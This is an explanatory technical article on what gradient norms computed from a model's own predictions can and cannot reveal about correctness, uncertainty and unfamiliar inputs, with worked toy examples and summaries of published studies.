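# What a model's gradient on its own output measures when there is no ground truth

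## Gradients, labels and what is used when the label is missing

In machine learning, a gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter of a model, giving the rate at which the model's error changes as that parameter changes. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with a known correct answer, called the label, and uses the gradient to adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Once the model is in use, there is usually no label, because people mostly ask it questions whose answers they do not have. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the label with something else, often the model's own answer, and computing the gradient from that. They treat the size of the gradient as a sign that the answer is uncertain, that the input is unusual, or that the model has made a mistake.

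A true-label gradient is computed using the correct answer as the label. When the correct answer is unknown, a stand-in label replaces it. If the stand-in is the model's own output or a sample from its predictions, the gradient is called a self-labelled gradient.

### From parameters to a loss

The parameters, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Given an input $x$, the model assigns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. An image classifier's outputs are classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, and a language model's are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and returns a distribution over the possible next words.

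The last step is much the same in most of these networks. The earlier layers reduce the input to a feature vector $h$. A weight matrix $W$ multiplies $h$ to give one raw number, or logit, per possible output, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z = Wh.$$

*Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) gives the same equations for language models, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $W$ is called the unembedding matrix.

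Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and can answer only Sydney, Canberra (the correct answer) or Melbourne. Its feature vector is $h = (1.2, 1.6)$, which has length $\sqrt{1.44 + 2.56} = 2$, and $W$ holds six weights, two for each answer. The logits are about 1.95 for Sydney, 0.69 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. Their exponentials are 7, 2 and 1, so the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.7, Canberra 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1.

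Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

$$L(y) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

A model that gives the label probability 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. With natural logarithms, the loss in the toy case is 0.36 if the label is Sydney, 1.61 if it is Canberra and 2.30 if it is Melbourne. The label can also be a set of weights $q_k$ over several answers, and the loss is then the weighted average $-\sum_k q_k \log p(k \mid x)$.

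### The gradient, and why it needs a label

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(y)$ collects the derivative of this loss with respect to every parameter. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, start from the standard training update,

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L,$$

in which the gradient's direction sets the direction of the move and its magnitude, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$, sets the distance. The gradient norm is that magnitude, a single number for the length of the vector. Most often it is the Euclidean length, though some methods add up the absolute values of the entries instead. Statisticians have a close relative of the loss gradient which they call the score: the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ itself. For cross-entropy the two differ only in sign, so they have the same length.

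The question and the parameters determine the three probabilities, but the label $y$ determines which of the three losses to differentiate. A training step would raise Canberra's probability if the label were Canberra and Sydney's if it were Sydney. The gradients for the two labels are different vectors, generally with different lengths. So the gradient of the loss on a question is undefined until someone chooses $y$.

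### Answers made of many tokens

A language model's answer usually runs to several tokens. Jurafsky and Martin's example is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model might give "Charles" the highest probability as the first token; the program appends it to the text, runs the model again, and finds "Darwin" on top. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

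$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If "Charles" had probability 0.8 and "Darwin" 0.9, the token losses would be 0.22 and 0.11, and the answer's loss 0.33.

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each token contributes its own vector to the total. Vectors that point in opposing directions partly cancel, so the total is longer when the tokens' gradients align. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) deliberately keep these interactions by averaging over the tokens before taking the norm, so that the result reflects the whole sequence.

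A longer answer tends to have a larger loss because its loss sums more terms. Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, divide the loss by the number of tokens. Grünefeld and colleagues drop the logarithm and differentiate the average token probability. With either method, the gradient still depends on wording. "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" name the same man but are different token sequences with different losses, so a gradient computed on one phrasing is specific to that phrasing.

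### How the prediction came to replace the label

Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) introduced the method in its present form in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*. A related quantity had already been used in active learning, the practice of choosing which examples people should label. They used small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. For each test image, they treated the most probable class, $\hat{y}$, as the label and computed the gradient of $-\log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$. They then summarized the gradient with a few numbers, including its norm, minimum and maximum, for the whole network or for each layer. They took a large norm to mean that the network would need major re-learning if its prediction were true, and named the quantity "re-learning-stress".

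Rottmann later restated the guiding question in his section of *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety: "If the present prediction was true, how much re-learning would this require." The hypothesis is that wrong predictions conflict with the knowledge encoded in the network more than right ones do. This has to be tested empirically, since the same network produced the prediction.

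Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, extended the method to networks that draw boxes around objects in a picture and name what each box contains. They start with the gradient computed from the true label. The further the prediction is from the truth, the larger the loss, and the larger the gradient should be. They call this the "learning stress" that training on the example would put on the weights, and they warn that the correspondence can fail when the loss has many separate minima. They then replace the true label with the prediction, because the truth is not available when the detector is running. The gradient used in their experiments therefore measures how strongly training would adjust the network's weights "given that its own prediction is already correct", which is different from the quantity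 that motivated the method.

When Riedlinger and colleagues use a model's prediction as the label, they treat it as a constant, like a real label, even though it depends on $\theta$. Object detectors also make many predictions at once. If a single box served as the label for the whole picture, the loss would penalize every other box, including the correct ones, so they keep only the candidate boxes for the same object.

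Work on language models has since moved to free-form answers. One such paper, *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty*, also takes the derivative with respect to the model's internal representations of the input's meaning instead of its parameters.

### The stand-in labels

Researchers have also used substitutes other than the top answer. The table lists the main ones and the loss each produces on the Australian question.

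| Stand-in label | What takes the place of the correct answer | Loss in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Top or greedy answer | The most probable answer; for text, usually the most probable token at each step | 0.36 |
| Sampled answer | One answer drawn at random according to the model's probabilities | 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30 |
| Full predicted distribution | Every answer, weighted by its predicted probability | 0.80 |
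| Uniform target | Every answer, with equal weight | 1.42 |
| Fixed reply | The same text for every question | Depends on the reply's probability |

A gradient is self-labelled if its target comes from the model, such as the model's top answer, a sample or the predicted distribution. Gradients from a uniform target or a fixed reply are not self-labelled, although they still depend on the model's predictions through the loss.

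*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) uses the uniform target in a method called GradNorm, which averages the loss gradients for all the classes with equal weight and takes the norm of the result. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proposes a variant called ExGrad, which weights the classes by the model's own probabilities and takes the norm for each class before averaging. The order matters because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel when averaged, but their norms cannot cancel because norms are never negative.

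The choice of stand-in label can even reverse the signal, so the size of a gradient can't be interpreted without knowing which label was used. Huang and colleagues compared the uniform target with the model's top answer on a large image classifier. Familiar images gave larger gradients than images from unfamiliar categories when the target was uniform, but smaller ones when it was the top answer. This is because the classifier tends to put most of its probability on one class for familiar images, which is far from uniform and close to its own top answer. Lee and AlRegib used a "confounding label" that marks every class as correct at once, and found smaller gradients on familiar images.

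Kamat and colleagues compute the gradient for the fixed replies "Sure" and "Unfortunately", whatever the model would have answered, so that gradients can be compared across questions. To interpret each question's gradients, they compare them with averages over questions whose answers a judge has already marked as correct, incorrect or missing, so this later step still depends on ground truth.

### Correctness, confidence and familiarity

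Correctness is whether an answer matches the facts. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Familiarity is how well an input or answer fits what training has made likely for the model, whether or not it is true.

The three answers about Australia show that confidence, correctness and familiarity are different properties. Sydney has the highest confidence but is wrong, while Canberra is correct with a confidence of only 0.2. Melbourne is wrong and has a low probability here, but it is familiar in a broader sense, because much writing about Australia mentions it and a model trained on that writing will readily produce the name in other sentences about the country. Questions can also be familiar or unfamiliar. This one appears in many quizzes, but that doesn't guarantee a right answer.

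Familiarity is the hardest of the three to define, so experimenters usually test whether an input is out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind that the training data did not contain. Igoe and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier shown a picture of a cat. Every answer the classifier can give is wrong, so detecting that the input is unfamiliar also detects an error. This doesn't hold for language models, which can answer an unusual question correctly or a common one incorrectly.

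### Two kinds of uncertainty

Grünefeld and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a prediction may be uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data one collects, for instance because the question has several valid answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. If the question were "Name a large Australian city", a split between Sydney and Melbourne would be aleatoric and harmless. If the question asks for the capital, a split suggests that the model has not reliably learned the answer. Lee and AlRegib treat blur and bad weather in images as sources of aleatoric uncertainty because they add noise to the observation itself.

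One can make the division exact by imagining many settings of the parameters that all fit the training data reasonably well. Let $p$ be the probability that one such setting gives to a particular answer, and $\bar{p}$ the average over settings. Then

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

For Sydney, $\bar{p} = 0.7$ and the total is 0.21. If every setting gives 0.7, the epistemic part is zero. If half of them give 0.95 and half give 0.45, the average is still 0.7, but about 0.06 of the 0.21 is epistemic. Someone who sees only the 0.7 cannot tell these cases apart. Much of the interest in gradients comes from the hope that they can distinguish such cases, since a gradient describes how the output changes when the parameters change.

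### Measuring whether a signal works

To test such a signal, researchers need cases whose status they already know. They usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case, such as a wrong answer, above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have gradient norms of 5 and 2, and two right answers have norms of 3 and 1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives four pairs. The wrong answer has the larger norm in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

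AUROC measures only how well a signal ranks errors against correct answers, so it doesn't determine where to set an alarm threshold. When errors are rare, most of the alarms from a signal with a high AUROC can still be false. An AUROC also needs a baseline for comparison. In the digit experiments of Oberdiek and colleagues, the Euclidean gradient norm separated right from wrong classifications with an AUROC of 97.78%, averaged over ten networks. The network's highest output probability, which takes no gradient to compute, reached 97.82%.

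## Why a model's own label adds no information about the truth

A self-labelled gradient takes its label from the same model whose answer is in doubt, so any information it contains about the truth must already be in the model's parameters or in the question. The argument for this is easy to over-interpret.

### The circularity argument

Let $y^*$ be the true answer to a question $x$, and $\hat{y}$ the stand-in label. The argument has three premises.

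1. The program that produces $\hat{y}$ uses only the parameters $\theta$, the question $x$ and, if it samples the answer, some random numbers $r$.
2. The program that computes the gradient $G = \nabla_\theta L(\hat{y})$ uses only $\theta$, $x$ and $\hat{y}$.
3. The random numbers are unrelated to the true answer.

Together these make $G$ a function of $\theta$, $x$ and $r$. For a given model and question only $r$ can still vary, and $r$ carries no information about $y^*$. So

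$$p(y^* \mid \theta, x, G) = p(y^* \mid \theta, x).$$

Someone who knew the parameters and the question, and could compute everything that follows from them, would learn nothing more about the true answer from the gradient. The same is true of the gradient's norm, its direction and its entries for any one layer, because $G$ determines all of them. Drawing more samples only adds more random numbers. The argument also applies to a uniform target or a fixed reply, since either depends on even less than the model's own answer does. In the example about the capital of Australia, the calculation never uses the fact that the answer is Canberra.

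Information theorists call the general rule the data-processing inequality. Here it reads

$$I(y^*; G) \le I(y^*; \theta, x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the rule to models that train on generated text. Random sampling supplies a varied pool of candidates but no information about the target, and only a signal from outside can add any. Without one, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, put it, late rounds of self-training resemble distilling a model onto its own confident outputs.

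### The average gradient is exactly zero

When the label is a sample from the model's predictions, a stronger result holds. The score for an answer $y$ is $\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)$, and its average over the model's own predictions is

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, so the probability in front cancels. This leaves a sum of derivatives, which equals the derivative of the sum for any finite list of answers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so that derivative is zero. The proof doesn't depend on which answer is true, so the result holds even for a model that is always right or always wrong.

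The toy case confirms it. The loss for label $y$ is $\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$, and its derivative with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the label. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the derivatives are:

| Label | Probability | Sydney logit | Canberra logit | Melbourne logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Canberra | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
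| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For instance, the weighted average in the Canberra column is $0.14 - 0.16 + 0.02 = 0$. The gradients for the weights $W$ and all earlier parameters also average to zero, because the chain rule multiplies these logit derivatives by factors that don't depend on the label.

When labels come from the world and the true answers to a question follow a distribution $q$, the average gradient with respect to the logits is $p - q$, the gap between the prediction and the truth. For the capital of Australia, $q$ puts all the probability on Canberra and the average gradient is $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$, which is the error that training needs to correct. When the model supplies the labels, $q$ equals $p$, so the average gradient is zero.

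The same thing happens when the label is the full predicted distribution, treated as a constant target. The loss in the toy case is 0.80, but the gradient is exactly zero. Differentiating the target as well gives the gradient of the entropy, which is usually nonzero but still depends only on the parameters and the question.

The identity applies to the average of the gradient vectors. Methods such as ExGrad average their norms instead, which gives a positive number. The Fisher information, which is the average outer product of the gradient with itself, is also positive. Both quantities describe how widely the gradients scatter around zero.

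### The direction of the top answer's gradient

A single label involves no averaging, so the gradient for the top answer is usually not zero. For Sydney it is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises Sydney's logit and lowers the other two. If training adjusts only the weights $W$, with a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises Sydney's probability from 0.70 to 0.74 and cuts Canberra's from 0.20 to 0.17. With Canberra as the label, a step at the same learning rate would have raised Canberra's probability to 0.31.

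Any small enough gradient step on the model's own label makes the model more confident in the answer it already favoured, so a user can't learn from the gradient's direction whether that answer is right. The remaining information is the gradient's size, which for the logits shrinks as confidence rises. At a probability of 0.95, the entry for the chosen answer is −0.05.

A model can easily be confident in a wrong answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions. The five most confident wrong answers had an average probability of about 0.95 per token. Across all the questions, the average was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. The model confidently named the wrong person when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars.

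### A fact that changes after training

Suppose a model finishes training in March and someone asks it who a country's prime minister is. It names the incumbent with a probability of 0.9, and it is right. In June the incumbent loses an election. The person asks again in July, in the same words, and the model gives the same answer with the same probability, but the answer is now wrong.

Suppose a model is asked who the prime minister is in March and again in July, after a new one has taken office. The parameters and the question are the same, so the self-labelled gradient is exactly the same (provided any sampling uses the same random numbers). An error detector that uses only this gradient must give the same result both times, and one of those results is wrong. The true-label gradient does change. If the model gives the old prime minister a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.02, the derivative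 of the loss with respect to the correct answer's logit goes from −0.1 to −0.98.

Including the date in the prompt would not make the gradient depend on who actually holds office. It would change $x$, and a model might have learned that answers about office holders go out of date. But suppose two possible histories are identical until the training data ends, and then the incumbent loses in June in one and wins in the other. A July prompt is the same in both, date included, so the gradient is the same too. The model could infer from the date that its answer might be out of date, but not whether it is.

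In Kazei's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47.3% of the questions about events before its training cutoff and 19.5% of those about later events. It also refused to answer 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff. Nearly all the later questions name a year, so the model could have been responding to the year without having any information about the event. It still answered many of the later questions, and wrong answers were common on both sides of the cutoff.

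### White's test: what labels from the world can expose

Gradients can reveal that a model is wrong when the outcomes come from the world. The econometrician Halbert White described a test that does this in "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models", published in Econometrica (1982). It compares two measures of how sharply a model's fit depends on its parameters:

$$A = -\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla^2_\theta \log p\right], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p \; (\nabla_\theta \log p)^{\top}\right].$$

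$A$ is the average curvature of the log-probability, and $B$ is the average outer product of the score with itself. Both averages are taken over real data, at the parameters that fit those data best. If the model can represent the process that generated the data, $A$ and $B$ are equal. So if they differ, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches that process. But *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* (Golden, Henley and colleagues, 2016) points out that a model can be misspecified and still have $A = B$.

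Suppose a model assumes that a thermometer's readings follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean $\mu$ and a variance of 1. The score for a reading $v$ is $v - \mu$ and the second derivative is −1, so $A = 1$ whatever the data. $B$ is the average of $(v - \mu)^2$, which at the best-fitting $\mu$ is the actual variance of the readings. If that variance is 4, then $B = 4$, and the mismatch with $A$ shows that the model is wrong. If every reading is exactly one degree above or below the mean, then $B = 1$ and the model passes, even though the readings are far from normally distributed.

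Now let the model generate the readings. They have a variance of 1 because the model says so, and $B = A$ however badly the real thermometer behaves. This is true in general. Differentiating the zero-mean identity once more gives

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\left[\nabla^2_\theta \log p(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\,(\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x))^{\top}\right] = 0,$$

so the two measures agree at every setting of the parameters when the model supplies its own outcomes. Someone who ran White's test on a language model using its sampled answers as data would see it pass, apart from sampling noise, even if every answer were false.

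With real outcomes, comparing $A$ and $B$ can reveal errors that ordinary measures of fit miss. Golden and colleagues simulated yes-or-no outcomes from a known formula and fitted two models to them. One had the correct form. The other left out two of the relevant terms and included an irrelevant variable and a wrong transformation. Their scores on the fitting data were almost equal (9295.69 and 9295.94), and a standard comparison showed no significant difference. But $A$ and $B$ were very similar for the correct model and quite different for the wrong one, and tests based on that difference performed well in the larger samples.

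### What the argument leaves open

The circularity argument holds for someone who can extract everything the parameters and the question imply, but nobody can do that with a large model. Training fitted the parameters to a great deal of true text, so $\theta$ and $x$ together may carry much information about $y^*$, spread over billions of numbers that no one can read directly. A gradient could make some of that information usable, as the output probabilities already do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that computation in general can improve access to the information in its inputs but can't add to it.

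Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly, including 45 of the 50 with the smallest gradient norms and 25 of the 50 with the largest. If a user then learns that the norm is small for a similar new question, they could reasonably raise their estimate that the answer is correct from 70% to 90%. This is compatible with the circularity argument, because the user started out knowing much less than the parameters contain. But the user needed the 100 marked answers to discover the pattern.

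Other internal quantities also show such patterns. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the hidden states (the vectors of numbers inside the network) of three language models, taken before the model had produced any of its answer. The classifiers separated questions the model could answer from ones it got wrong in all eight attempts, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.95. Question length alone reached at most 0.58, and the popularity of the question's subject at most 0.60. Here too, the experimenters already knew which of the training questions the model could answer.

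*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies, in an idealized theoretical setting, a detector that must learn to recognize false statements. The task is typically impossible if the detector trains only on correct statements, but it becomes tractable if the training data also includes false statements labelled as false.

The question can also bring in new evidence. If a search tool adds this morning's news to the prompt, $x$ depends on the current state of the world, so the probabilities and the gradient can both change after the June election. They may change for the worse if the retrieved article is wrong. An outside judge can also supply information, provided it is independent of the model. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* warns that a judge that drifts along with the model it grades stops being an external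 signal.

### Whether a model's internals contain more than its output

A model's hidden states may contain information about an error that its answer and stated probabilities don't reveal. The gradient passes through those states, so it might reflect that information too. The circularity argument doesn't rule this out, since hidden states are also functions of $\theta$ and $x$. Whether it happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what one compares the hidden states with.

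In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of correctness in models' hidden states. They took 50 questions with known answers and recorded the hidden state about 70% of the way through the network for each correct and incorrect answer. The average difference between the correct and incorrect states gave a direction, and they scored new candidate answers by how far their hidden states lay along it. In an early version of the paper, which covered five models, this score did better than the length-adjusted probability of the answer's text by up to 32 percentage points on science questions.

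The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which popular misconceptions can lead people and models to false answers. The direction beat the output score there for all five models, by 38 to 52 points. It did worse on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible way to finish a sentence. Even a direction found with HellaSwag's own questions fell below the output score for two of three models, by 4.7 and 16.4 points. When a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, using the direction to choose among five attempts barely changed accuracy, at 35.3% against 36.0%. Hidden states can therefore hold information that one common output score misses, but comparing them with a single score can't show that they hold more than the whole output does.

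The TruthfulQA result also depends on having the right labels. In the three smallest models, a direction found with science questions improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction found with TruthfulQA's own questions. Without labels, we also couldn't tell which end of a direction corresponds to correct answers.

The gains were much smaller in an experiment with a stronger baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), the baseline combined the answer's text, token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples and features of the prompt. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on an open-ended task and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. However, the open-ended task left little room for improvement. The models had to give catalogue codes for security weaknesses and attack techniques,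 and the code alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the two models.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state classifiers in ordinary text generation. The hidden states did better in a controlled puzzle about an ant walking on a grid, where nothing in a proposed final position shows whether it is right. On short paths, the hidden states scored 0.70 and the model's output scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54.

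Difficulty is another confounder, because a classifier can do well by recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states read early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, though they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Kazei measured how much hidden states improved on predictions from the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty. On Kazei's own questions, the gain for Qwen3-1.7B was about 3 points or less. On two standard question sets, the gain for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points, which was 5.7 times the gain for Qwen3-1.7B on one set and 2.2 times on the other. That baseline left out the model's output probabilities, so even Llama's gains don't establish that the hidden states held more information than the output did.

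### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without correct labels, estimating a model's overall accuracy on a new set of questions requires assumptions, even if we don't try to judge single answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for arbitrary classifiers. Even with complete knowledge of the labelled data from the old setting and the inputs in the new one, we can determine the new accuracy only if some assumption about how the data shifted fixes how the correct labels relate to the new inputs.

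A screening rule shows why. Suppose that half the patients at a clinic have a certain disease, that 90% of the sick cough and that 30% of the healthy do. A rule that calls everyone with a cough sick is right 80% of the time. At a new clinic, 78% of patients cough, and nobody has tested them for the disease. There are two common assumptions about what changed:

- Under covariate shift, a cough means the same as before: 75% of coughers are sick, and 87.5% of the others are healthy. The rule's accuracy falls to about 78%.
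- Under label shift, the disease produces coughs at the same rates as before, so 80% of the new patients must be sick. The rule's accuracy rises to 86%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any statistic computed from the rule and those data, including an average of self-labelled gradients, would have the same value. We could not use it to tell whether accuracy had fallen or risen. The example of the new prime minister is even clearer, because the questions stay the same and only the right answer changes.

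Garg and colleagues also showed that estimates can work well when the assumptions hold. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses labelled data from the old setting to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of examples below it equals the error rate. The share of new examples below that threshold is then the estimated error rate for the new data. On a range of image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. A threshold on gradient norms would rely on a similar assumption, that a given norm goes with roughly the same error rate in the new data as in the old.

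## What the size of the gradient is made of

We can work out the gradient for a network's final layer by hand. Its norm is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, multiplied by the length of the feature vector. Once the model has made its prediction, we can get both numbers without computing a gradient.

### The final layer in closed form

The derivatives of $-\log p(y)$ with respect to the logits form the vector $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ has 1 at label $y$ and 0 elsewhere. Each logit is a row of $W$ multiplied by $h$, so the chain rule gives

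$$\nabla_W\,[-\log p(y)] = (p - e_y)\,h^{\top}.$$

This is a table with one row per answer and one column per feature. With Sydney as the label, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.3 \\ 0.2 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.36 & -0.48 \\ 0.24 & 0.32 \\ 0.12 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Squaring the six entries, adding them up and taking the square root gives 0.75. The lengths of the two vectors give the same result, because for any table of this kind

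$$\lVert (p - e_y)\,h^{\top} \rVert = \lVert p - e_y \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert,$$

which here is $0.374 \times 2$. The table below gives the norms for the Australian question, and for a more confident model whose feature vector has the same length.

| Target | Norm at probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Norm at probabilities 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney (the model's top answer) | 0.75 | 0.05 |
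| Canberra (the correct answer) | 2.14 | 2.79 |
| Melbourne | 2.32 | 2.79 |
| Average of the three norms, weighted by probability | 1.18 | 0.10 |
| Uniform target | 0.91 | 1.58 |

The weighted average is the expected gradient length, which researchers also use to choose examples for labelling.

Both models are wrong, and the second is more confident. Its true-label gradient norm is larger than the first model's (2.79 against 2.14), as it should be, but its self-labelled norm is much smaller (0.05 against 0.75). A user who took a small self-labelled norm as a good sign would trust the worse prediction more.

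The gradient norm for the top answer is close to a restatement of confidence. $\lVert p - e_y \rVert$ lies between 1 and 1.41 times $1 - p(y)$, regardless of the other probabilities. If we add up absolute values instead of taking the Euclidean length, the gradient norm is exactly $2(1 - p(y))$ times the sum of the absolute feature values. This helps explain why Oberdiek and colleagues got almost identical AUROCs from the gradient norm and the highest output probability on handwritten digits.

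Feature length is the other factor, and its scale is partly arbitrary. Suppose an engineer halves every weight in $W$ and changes the layer before it so that $h$ doubles. The logits and probabilities stay the same for every input, but the final-layer gradient norm doubles. So norms from different models are not directly comparable. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) plots feature lengths for four vision networks of the same architecture, dividing by each network's average length to put them on a common scale.

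Within one model, the feature length can still vary from input to input. It varies little in the many language models that rescale the final hidden state to a standard size before multiplying it by $W$. The final-layer gradient norm in these models therefore depends almost entirely on the output probabilities.

### With and without the logarithm

Some methods differentiate the probability itself instead of its logarithm. The two gradients point in the same direction but have different lengths:

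$$\nabla p(y) = p(y)\, \nabla \log p(y).$$

For the Australian question, removing the logarithm changes the norms from 0.75, 2.14 and 2.32 to 0.52, 0.43 and 0.23, so Sydney's norm goes from the smallest of the three to the largest.

With only two possible answers and a feature length of 2, the norm is $2.83\,(1-p)$ with the logarithm and $2.83\,p(1-p)$ without it.

| Probability of the answer | Norm of the gradient of log p | Norm of the gradient of p |
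|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.80 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The norm of the gradient of $\log p$ falls steadily as $p$ grows, whereas the norm of the gradient of $p$ peaks at one half. If the label is always the top answer, its probability is at least one half, so both norms fall as $p$ grows. The choice between them matters more when a program samples the answer, because a sample can be very improbable and would then have a large gradient with the logarithm and almost none without it. Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate token probabilities without the logarithm, so an improbable token contributes as little to their signal as a nearly certain one.

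### GradNorm

GradNorm, the method that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the closed form with a uniform target. For each image, it takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the final layer's weights and adds up the absolute values. With $C$ classes, the result is

$$\Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big) \times \Big(\sum_k \big|\, p_k - \tfrac{1}{C} \,\big|\Big).$$

For the Australian question, the score is $2.8 \times 0.73 = 2.05$. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it would be 3.62. GradNorm flags an image as unfamiliar if its score falls below a threshold.

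Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The unfamiliar images came from four other collections, covering plants and animals, scenes, places and textures, with no categories in common with ImageNet. For each method, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. This false-positive rate averaged 54.7% for GradNorm and 71.0% for the energy score, the best competing method based on the network's output. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. The AUROCs were 86.3% for GradNorm and 82.7% for the energy score. On a second network, the false-positive rates were 41.0% and 51.3%, respectively.

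Taking the gradient from the final layer alone gave the lowest false-positive rate. Using every parameter in the network raised the rate to 69.4%, and using the earliest block of layers raised it to 73.5%. The advantage also shrank in bigger networks. Tripling the width of the 101-layer network lowered the AUROC from 84.6% to 78.9%.

The closed form also explains why the uniform target worked better than the top answer. In this network, familiar images tended to have more confident predictions and larger feature values. With the uniform target, both factors are larger for familiar images, so their product separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than either factor alone. The feature values alone gave an AUROC of 74.7%, and the probabilities alone gave 81.7%. With the top answer as the label, one factor is larger for familiar images and the other is smaller, so they partly cancel.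 In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the two groups overlapped heavily with this label, and the false-positive rate on one collection was 48 percentage points higher than with the uniform target.

### Confounding labels

Lee and AlRegib had expected the opposite a year earlier, when they used a confounding label that marks every class as correct. They reasoned that the network would only need to connect its existing features to this impossible label if the image was familiar, but would also need to learn new features if the image was unfamiliar, which would require a larger update.

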